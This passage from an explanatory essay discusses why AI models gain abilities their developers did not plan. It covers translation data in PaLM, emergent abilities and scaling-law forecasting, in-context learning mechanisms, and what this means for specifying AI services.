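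If Anthropic's account is accurate, this explanation is wrong, and the post's only evidence against the denial is the pattern of scores. But outsiders can't settle the question, because the mix of training data is proprietary and Anthropic has withheld details of the research advances behind the model's overall improvement. A position between the two is that training a model to repair faulty programs, with automatic tests to check the repairs, teaches it much of what it needs to find security flaws, even if no training task mentions security. In that case, the denial could be true and the skill would still be close to what the developers were aiming for.

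Anthropic soon documented the skill. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for two successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gave cybersecurity its own summary and set of tests, alongside coding and scientific reasoning.

### Was the ability in the data all along?

An ability that nobody trained for sometimes comes from relevant examples in the training data that nobody noticed. Translation is the best-studied case. General models such as GPT-3 and PaLM turned out to translate quite well, although their developers had not deliberately included translations in the training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the source of PaLM's ability in its training data, which consisted of 780 billion tokens of conversations, web pages, books and code.

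They used one program to identify the language of each word, which let them find passages containing both English and another language, and a second program to match sentences that had the same meaning. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence, which came to more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages. The dedicated Google system in Drexler's account of translation learned from tens of millions of pairs, so PaLM's training data happened to include roughly as many. The accidental pairs were also good training data. An ordinary French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a human translation, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of deliberately collected pairs.

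To test whether PaLM needed the translations found in its training data, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model with and without them. Passages containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but replacing them cut a one-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. An eight-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model still scored 17.3 after the researchers removed all the non-English text they could detect, although it could do this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Their filters probably missed some foreign text, and a large model may be able to use these languages' similarities to English.

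So the objection is largely right about small models, but the results suggest that it gets weaker as models grow. We can only guess how weak it becomes for the full PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, because nobody retrained that model without the translations.

The search also revealed translation ability that earlier tests had missed. Researchers normally prompted PaLM with the English names of languages, such as "French:", but web pages often label a French translation "Français:". Switching to the native names improved translation out of English by an average of 14 points on another 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five example translations in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. Reading the training data is therefore another way to find out what a model can do, but only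 people who have the data can do this, and they still have to decide what to look for.

The same objection applies to the other cases, though there is less evidence for it. The internet is full of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and one could plausibly begin with "Let's think step by step", so the prompt may have worked by steering the model towards that kind of text. Veo 3 segmented pictures better when the researchers asked for a green background than for a white one, and they suspect this is because its training videos included green screens. Nobody has reported how many solved mazes were in those videos. Mythos Preview's training data very likely included public code or published reports of past flaws, both of which would have been relevant.

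### Three meanings of "unplanned"

An ability can be unplanned because it was not an objective of training, because the data contained no examples of it, or because nobody expected it. People often confuse these reasons, and the four cases differ in which ones apply.

| Ability | An objective of training? | In the data? | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's translation | No | Yes, over 30 million sentence pairs | Yes, since earlier general models could translate |
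| Step-by-step arithmetic | Apparently not | Very probably, as worked solutions | In part, since worked examples in the prompt already helped |
| Veo 3's maze solving | No | Unknown | Only by analogy with language models |
| Mythos Preview's security skill | No, according to Anthropic | Very probably | The kind of skill was, but not the size of the jump |

The first meaning is the easiest to satisfy. No practical ability is an objective of pretraining, so all the abilities that come from it are unplanned in this sense, including the ones developers count on. The second is much harder to establish, and none of these cases clearly meets it. The third depends on whose expectations are considered. Anthropic routinely tested its models for security skills, and the AI Security Institute had tracked such skills since 2023, so neither was surprised by a model that was good at security.

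Drexler's cost argument concerns the first meaning, because it depends on what developers optimise a system to do. His claim that a translation system would lack abilities far from translation looks wrong for a translation service built on PaLM, because the same model solved 43% of a set of school mathematics problems when five words were added to the prompt. None of these experiments tested PaLM on route planning, which was Drexler's example, but arithmetic seems about as far from translation.

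Drexler also said that a vision system would not prove theorems, and Veo 3's results give little reason to doubt that. Its Sudoku solution probably came from the language model in front of it, and Guo and colleagues found it weak at abstract logic. Veo 3 did show a modest ability to plan a path, which Drexler treated as a separate specialism from vision. Segmentation and edge detection conflict less with his view, because a system can hardly generate a convincing video of a dog without representing where the dog ends and the grass begins. These abilities look like the by-products that his more careful wording allowed for. Specialised models were also still better at both tasks, as he would have predicted. None of this evidence bears on his remaining example, that an efficient path planner would not translate languages, because no one in these studies had optimised a model for a single task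 with tightly limited resources.

His prediction that small surprises would come before large ones fits the security case fairly well, since Claude Opus 4.6 had managed a few of the harder tasks before Mythos Preview managed ten times as many. But the interval was short. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models of February 2026 could barely do this kind of work even with most defences switched off, and by April Anthropic had announced a model that could do it against some of the most widely used software in the world.

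## Can developers predict which abilities a general model will have?

Before training a general model, developers can predict quite precisely how well it will predict text, but predicting which tasks it will be able to do is much harder.

The usual measure of text prediction is the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct next token, averaged over a text. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, data and parameters, and the formulas for such curves are called scaling laws. A simple one is:

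L(C) = c/C^γ + h

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, h is a floor the loss never falls below, and c and γ are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If γ is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above h. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe how closely such curves fit over several orders of magnitude. They argue that this makes large models a safer investment, because a company can estimate what a given improvement will cost.

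Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the daily weather, which is much harder to forecast. Specific abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

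The average loss reveals little about any one task, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives these answers a probability of 99% instead of 1%. The average loss, which might be around 2, falls by only about 0.000005. That change is too small to notice, and could equally come from slightly better French spelling.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

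*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. In one case, a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the computation.

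Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring usually creates the jump. As in the earlier 50-step example, a model has to get every step right, which has probability p^L for L steps with accuracy p and independent errors. For ten steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole task is right |
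|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As a model's accuracy per step rises, the number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the chance of getting every step right stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time will usually score zero on a test of 100 ten-step problems, so it appears to have no ability.

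Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They concluded that the reported cases were probably artefacts, but did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

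This is a good explanation of why many charts have a sharp bend in them. It is less helpful to a customer, who needs the whole sum to be right and has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. In principle a developer could forecast the accuracy of each step and calculate the whole-task success rate from it, but small errors compound. On a ten-step task, if the forecast is 0.99 per step and the true figure is 0.95, the success rate is about 60% instead of 90%. The developer also has to know the steps in advance. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on some of these tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, and they pointed out that they could not predict from this when the scores would start to rise.

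Some abilities also appear abruptly when scoring is continuous rather than right-or-wrong. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and gave them twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school mathematics and exam questions in English and Chinese, models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, and the abrupt change remained. A developer who uses the same data can now watch for a loss of 2.2, but the weaker models' results did not show where the threshold would be. The number probably doesn't apply to other data, because losses on different texts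 are not comparable.

Chance also seems to affect which abilities a model develops. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one that succeeds at a task and one that fails. Larger models succeed more often. The probability of success may therefore rise smoothly with size, even when a chart with one model of each size shows a sudden jump.

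Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked abilities emerging during training. They used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models at the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did, and others learned it at very different times. When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave the right number was tiny in one saved version and much higher in the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

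That is hard to explain as an artefact of scoring, since a probability is a continuous measure. The models and tasks were very small, though, and the larger models were more reliable, so chance may matter less for the models that companies sell. There may also be warning signs before an ability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using an earlier change inside the network to predict when individual training runs would develop a copying mechanism that the researchers already knew to look for. The predictions passed a blind test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand.

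### Forecasting the score on a known test

Most forecasting research starts with an existing test and asks how a future or larger model will score on it. Even these scores are hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring. The log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training computation for about 90% of the questions in a science set. The share fell to about 40% once they compared the right answer with the wrong options.

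Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 3%, but raises that of one wrong option from 0.5% to 4%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become more likely to produce the right answer. Smooth scores can also be hard to predict. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed out some of the jumps in the 2023 paper, barely made prediction easier.

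Forecasts based on loss work for only some tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or jumped. Results also depended on the details of the set-up. On one common-sense test, scores went up and down in one research group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, which used more answer choices per question and differed in other details.

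*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic and presents a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training computation. The two results are easier to reconcile if the law depends on keeping the training recipe fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same, though even then the relation between loss and ability is not always predictable. Developers also train models further after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which this further training produced large differences between models that had used similar amounts of computation. A company that changes its data and later training with each generation, as companies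 tend to, can't rely much on a curve fitted to its earlier models.

The most accurate recent forecasts come from a neural network trained to make them. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the network to predict a model's test scores in the last 80% of a training run from its scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigned to individual words. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. Predictions from a standard curve relating loss to accuracy were off by 3.56 points, even though they used the actual future loss. The standard curve's errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for familiar ones.

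The scores varied little between models, which makes an error of two points less impressive. On ten standard tests, always guessing the average score of earlier models would have given errors of only 2.4 to 8.8 points. The new method reduced the error from 6.6 points to 0.5 on one of these tests, but only from 7.0 to 5.3 on another. It also requires a training run that is already under way and early scores on the test being predicted.

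People outside the leading companies rarely have this information, so they use finished models instead. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard tests. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80%. They then fitted S-shaped curves to predict a model's score on a harder task from its three numbers. Curves fitted to 47 weaker models predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones well, including on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They also published forecasts in advance, which held up on models released in the following months. A similar curve, fitted to the results of much weaker models, predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of multi-step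 work with tools.

This is probably the best evidence against the view that emergent abilities are unpredictable in general. But the 97% describes eight tests that the researchers chose, and an ability that has little to do with those tests could vary differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, has a similar limitation. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The paper extends that trend to 2028, but the projected score doesn't show what a model that reached it would be able to do.

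Forecasts also depend on how hard people will work to get the most out of a model. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that in early 2026 the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would be 55% with a simple scaffold and 85% with stronger elicitation.

### Fine-tuning a small model to see what is coming

All these methods struggle when every existing model scores at chance, because a flat line contains no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way round this. If they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, the scores began to rise at a higher loss, in other words in weaker models. More examples moved the starting point further. They described the pattern with two formulas:

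Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and measured how E changed. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to estimate when a model without fine-tuning will begin to succeed.

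Researchers used models with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which larger models would start to improve on four tests, and their estimates were within 0.1 of the true value. That margin is wider than it may appear, because in another of their experiments, on difficult programming problems, a gap of 0.15 in loss corresponded to a more than fourfold difference in model size.

The method predicted abilities that required up to about four times as much computation on two of the tests, and about twice as much on the other two. PaLM's success on the word-meaning test came after an eightfold increase, which would have been beyond the method's range. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold increase in computation for abilities that smaller models already showed. The method can be used only on a task that somebody has named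 and has training examples for.

### Foreseeing an ability that has no test

Almost all the progress has been in forecasting scores on known tests, which is a different problem from foreseeing an ability that nobody has thought to test. Even the "unseen" tasks in Hu and colleagues' work were existing tests. Their forecasting network had not been trained on those tasks, but it did receive early scores from them.

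*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 scales for what a task demands, with written instructions for rating any question on each. A model's ability profile shows how well it performs at different levels of these demands. Researchers can use the profile to estimate whether the model will succeed at a new question, including one from an unfamiliar benchmark. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same general idea to jobs by giving more weight to the demands that matter most for a given piece of work. Such a profile is more useful to a buyer than an average score, which gives little indication of which cases will fail.

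With a profile, someone could assess route planning in a translation model without first building a route-planning test. They would still have to think to assess that ability, and they would need either the model or a good forecast of its profile. The 18 scales would also have to include whatever the task requires.

Existing tests leave some large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks by the capabilities they measure, and found 31 on offensive hacking and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. More specialised tests, such as the security exercises that Mythos Preview took, cover some of these abilities, but people had to recognise each ability as worth testing before they could write a test for it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) automates some of this work by having one model invent tasks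 for another and judge the answers. This may well find abilities that people would have missed, but it requires a model that already exists, so it doesn't predict them.

The kind of prediction a developer needs depends on what the service specification covers. If it requires only that the service translate Finnish contracts to a certain standard, running a known test on the finished service is enough. Forecasts are then mainly useful for planning what to offer when the next model arrives. They can also support limited statements about risk, for example that the next model is unlikely to pass a particular hacking test.

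But a specification that says what a service *cannot* do needs the second kind, which the services picture relied on. Accurate forecasts on a hundred tests do not show that the model has no other abilities. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. The company behind the game could have predicted the quality of its stories perfectly without knowing this.

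## Why can no complete list of abilities be written for a model that learns from its prompt?

AI Dungeon's players could change the subject just by typing, because a language model can pick up a task from its prompt alone. Researchers call this in-context learning. It means that finishing a model's training doesn't settle which tasks the model can do, even if the developer never changes it again.

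### The same weights, a new task

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning famous. In 2020 the usual way to give a language model a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the examples in the prompt instead. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

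"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes some deliberately odd tasks. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples in its prompt, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. When letters were instead moved from the end of a word to the front, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", the figures were 4%, 22% and 38%. But examples did not help GPT-3 read words spelled backwards, and it scored below 0.5% even with a hundred.

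Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning these tasks on the spot or recognising them from its training. They thought puzzles like these were unlikely to be in the training data, but could not be certain. If a prompt can only select a task that appeared in training, a complete list of abilities exists in principle, though nobody has read enough of the training data to write it. If the model can also learn new tasks from a prompt, even the training data doesn't contain a complete list.

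### Counting the tasks

A fixed service, such as a classic translation system, is a function of its input, y = f(x). A general model is a function y = f(c, x), where c is the context, or whatever comes before the input in the prompt. Each choice of c gives a different function of x. With twenty pairs of English and French sentences as context, the model translates the next sentence. With twenty emails labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", it sorts the next email.

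The number of such functions is enormous even for a single clerical decision. Suppose a firm describes each email by n yes/no features, such as whether the sender is a new customer and whether the email mentions a refund. There are 2^n kinds of email. A rule for forwarding emails to a manager gives a yes or a no for each kind, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Three features give 8 kinds of email and 256 rules. Five features give 32 kinds of email and about 4.3 billion rules, which would take 136 years to write out at one per second. Seven features give about 3.4 × 10^38 rules.

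The 4.3 billion rules are possible tasks, and a model may be unable to do most of them. But with five features, a prompt can include a table with the right answer for each of the 32 kinds of email. A model that can reliably look up a line in a table can then apply any of the rules. On Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, the model already has all these abilities, because for each rule there is a prompt that lets it succeed.

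It's natural to object that this is one ability, looking things up, and not 4.3 billion. That seems right to me, and it suggests replacing the list with a description of what the tasks have in common. Such a description can also include limits. An arbitrary rule on n features takes 2^n bits to write down, one for each kind of email. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 1.7 million bits. That is enough for any rule on 20 features, but too little for most rules on 21, however good the model is. (Without a limit on length there may be no bound at all, since researchers have proved that a single fixed network could in principle compute anything computable, given the right prompt.)

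### Recognising a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the view that models recognise tasks. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the model can infer that nationality is the relevant part of the pattern and continue with "Polish". In symbols:

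p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the concepts the model picked up in training, where a concept is roughly a kind of document or task. (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral.) Examples in the prompt shift the probabilities of the concepts. If a model starts by giving the right concept a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives, the probability rises to about 50% after two examples and 99% after four. The model has only identified the task, though it seems to have learned it very quickly.

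To test this, Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what follows what, and trained small models on them. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training documents came from only one concept, when they contained random transitions, and when the prompts used five concepts absent from the training data. If large language models worked only this way, their abilities would form a fixed, though unknown, list.

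### Learning a rule on the spot

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) found a case that recognition can't explain. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on linear regression problems instead of text. Each problem has a hidden list of 20 weights, w. The prompt gives several inputs x, each a list of 20 numbers, with their outputs y = w · x, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The model must then predict the output for a new input.

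Least squares, the standard statistical method, can normally determine 20 weights exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. Its training included 32 million lists of weights, but using the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 lists did about as well as the original, although its best match would have given an error of about 0.5. The transformer must therefore have been working out new weights from the prompt.

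One theory is that the network runs a learning algorithm inside its forward pass, the single run that turns an input into a prediction. The leading candidate is gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If the guess starts at zero, one step of size η changes it to η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is:

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

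Each earlier output yᵢ counts for more when its input xᵢ is more similar to x. A transformer can compute this sum with attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier tokens and draws information from them. Later layers can take further steps. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, review work by several groups who showed that transformers can carry out gradient descent and reported that trained ones did. But when Garg and colleagues tried essentially the formula for a single step as a baseline, the transformer was far more accurate.

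### The parts that do the work

A transformer's attention is divided into many small units called heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that one kind, the induction head, accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. When an induction head reaches a token that appeared earlier, it finds the token that followed it and makes the model more likely to output that token again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

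Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. When they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

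Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the idea on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact code for the task in the prompt. Adding this code to a model's internal computation lets the model do the task without examples. Disabling function-vector heads badly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the few heads that did both jobs stayed active.

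Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads also mattered more on that measure in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. Induction heads can also be essential to particular tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small language models did no better than chance on artificial token sequences once the researchers disabled these heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the simpler induction mechanism may help the function-vector mechanism develop.

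### When does a model learn, and when does it recognise?

The best recent evidence is that a single design can either recognise a memorised task or learn a new one from the prompt, depending on its training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before, according to a table of probabilities, and varied the number of tables. With few tables, the network memorised them and used the prompt to identify the right one, much as Xie and colleagues proposed. With many, it used an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the prompt, and could handle tables that were not in its training data. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first, then switched to memorising with more training.

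This may explain why the earlier experiments disagreed, since Xie and colleagues used five concepts and Garg and colleagues used at least 10,000 lists of weights. A general model's training data is far more varied than either. That is a reason to expect some real learning from prompts, but not proof, because the same model could memorise common tasks and learn only some of the rare ones.

Researchers have not settled how models learn from examples in a prompt. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one camp as holding that the examples only help a model locate tasks it learned in pretraining. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites regression experiments in which transformers failed when the prompts differed from those in training, which would be strange if they had implemented least squares. But Garg and colleagues had found their model fairly robust to such changes, including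 inputs twice the usual size. A plausible reading is that these networks learn procedures that work near their training data and break down further away, but nobody knows where the breakdown begins for a large language model.

Even a full account of how a model learns from its prompt wouldn't give a complete list of its abilities. An induction head is simple enough to describe in a sentence, but the patterns it can continue depend on what people put in the prompt.

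### Learning a language from one book

Later models could read much longer prompts, and researchers tried to teach them a whole language. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes a 2023 benchmark in which models translate to and from Kalamang using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. For comparison, Garrett Tanzer, one of the benchmark's creators, read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the sentences over several weeks. The first models did worse than Tanzer, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in all the materials at once, came close.

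It looked as if the model had studied a grammar and applied it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, checked by splitting the book into its example sentences and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, and its explanations of the grammar. They gave each part to a smaller Gemini model and scored the translations on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation:

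| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences. In translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but this gap fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly and added word-by-word notes. Scores depended mainly on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt, which is probably why the book's explanations helped at all. Fine-tuning a small translation model on the example sentences for an hour gave a similar score into Kalamang, but a lower one into English.

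The model had learned something new from its prompt, but not what people first thought. A specification that listed "learns a language from a grammar book" would have described the wrong ability.

Newer models can apply grammatical rules given in the prompt, within limits. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages, put the complete rules in the prompt and asked for exact translations. Because the vocabulary was new, the languages could not have appeared in the training data. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language might need. It also fell noticeably for sentences over 20 words. The order of subject, verb and object made little difference, but the writing system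 mattered a lot, and results were very poor for Hebrew script with vowel marks.

For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts at Tencent and Fudan University built a broader test from material such as the laws of a fictional country and manuals for new products. GPT-5.1, since superseded, did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. Without the material, the one model tested solved fewer than 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on the prompt. Models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving about 12% of those tasks on average.

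### Describing classes of tasks

These results follow enough of a pattern that a useful specification seems possible. The yes/no rules from the counting argument are a good place to look for one, because researchers can generate as many rules as they like. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to learn several classes of these rules from examples. An "and" rule gives a yes when certain features all have the right values, such as "new customer and no refund". A parity rule gives a yes when an odd number of certain features are present. The table shows the transformers' accuracy on the last case in each prompt and the number of distinct rules in each class, which follows from the class's definition.

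| Class of rule | Possible rules | Cases in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" rules on 28 features | About 23 trillion | 70 | 100% |
| Parity of 2 features out of 10 | 45 | 140 | 54% |
| Parity of 3 features out of 20 | 1,140 | 140 | 49% |
| Parity of any of 20 features | About 1 million | 140 | 51% |

The transformers learned any of 23 trillion "and" rules but couldn't pick the right one of 45 parity rules, so the number of rules in a class is a poor guide to whether a model can learn them. Identifying one of the two relevant features in a parity rule doesn't help, because that feature alone predicts the answer no better than guessing, which is right about 50% of the time. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that parity is also provably hard for ordinary gradient-based training.

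A specification could therefore name classes of tasks instead of individual ones. Garg and colleagues' definition of learning a class already has the right form. A model M learns a class of functions up to an error ε if

E[ℓ(M(P), f(x))] ≤ ε

Here P is a prompt with a given number of examples of a function f, followed by a new input x, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The average covers functions drawn from the class and inputs drawn from a stated range. A provider might promise, for example, that after seeing 70 labelled emails its service will apply "and" rules on up to 28 features with at least 99% accuracy. Petty and colleagues' results suggest a similar promise for translation, with limits on the number of grammar rules, sentence length and script.

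Such a clause covers trillions of tasks in one line, and anyone can test it by sampling. But it guarantees only average performance, so the service can fail completely on one customer's rule if that rule is unusual. Whether the service meets the clause also depends on which examples are in the prompt. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers could learn parity rules on a few features after all when they were trained and tested on prompts that began with a short sequence of examples chosen to identify the rule.

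This makes it much riskier to promise what a service *cannot* learn. The failures on parity came from small networks that had to answer in one pass. Gaussian elimination can solve these parity problems from 140 examples, so a service that lets its model write and run programs could probably solve them too. The evidence on large language models is also limited. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that GPT-4 and two other models could learn "and" rules on seven features at least as well as a method that copies the answer from the most similar example. They point out that seven features allow 2^128 rules, but only 2,187 of those are "and" rules, so success on them is little evidence about the rest.

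### The part that the user writes

Suppose a company sells a translation service built on a general model and has tested it on Finnish contracts. A customer pastes in a Kalamang word list and a few hundred example sentences, then asks for a translation. If the service passes the text on to the model, it may now translate Kalamang, though the company has never measured how well. Although the company supplied the weights and the first lines of the prompt, the customer supplied the material that defines the task, and so in effect wrote part of the specification at run time.

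Drexler's point about fixed releases still holds for the weights, but the context is also part of the system and can differ every time. Olsson and colleagues observed that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate. A test result therefore applies to the model together with the prompts the testers used, and a customer who uploads a new 400-page manual is using a combination nobody has tested.

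## Do narrow specialist models also have abilities nobody planned?

Specialists designed AlphaFold 2 for a single task in biology, much as Drexler imagined, but biologists began finding other uses for it almost immediately after DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) described it in July 2021. It is a good test case because one might expect a narrow model's abilities to match its specification quite closely. Most narrow scientific models accept one kind of data and return one kind of result, so people can't give them a new job by writing a different prompt, as they can with a general model.

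### One chain, one structure

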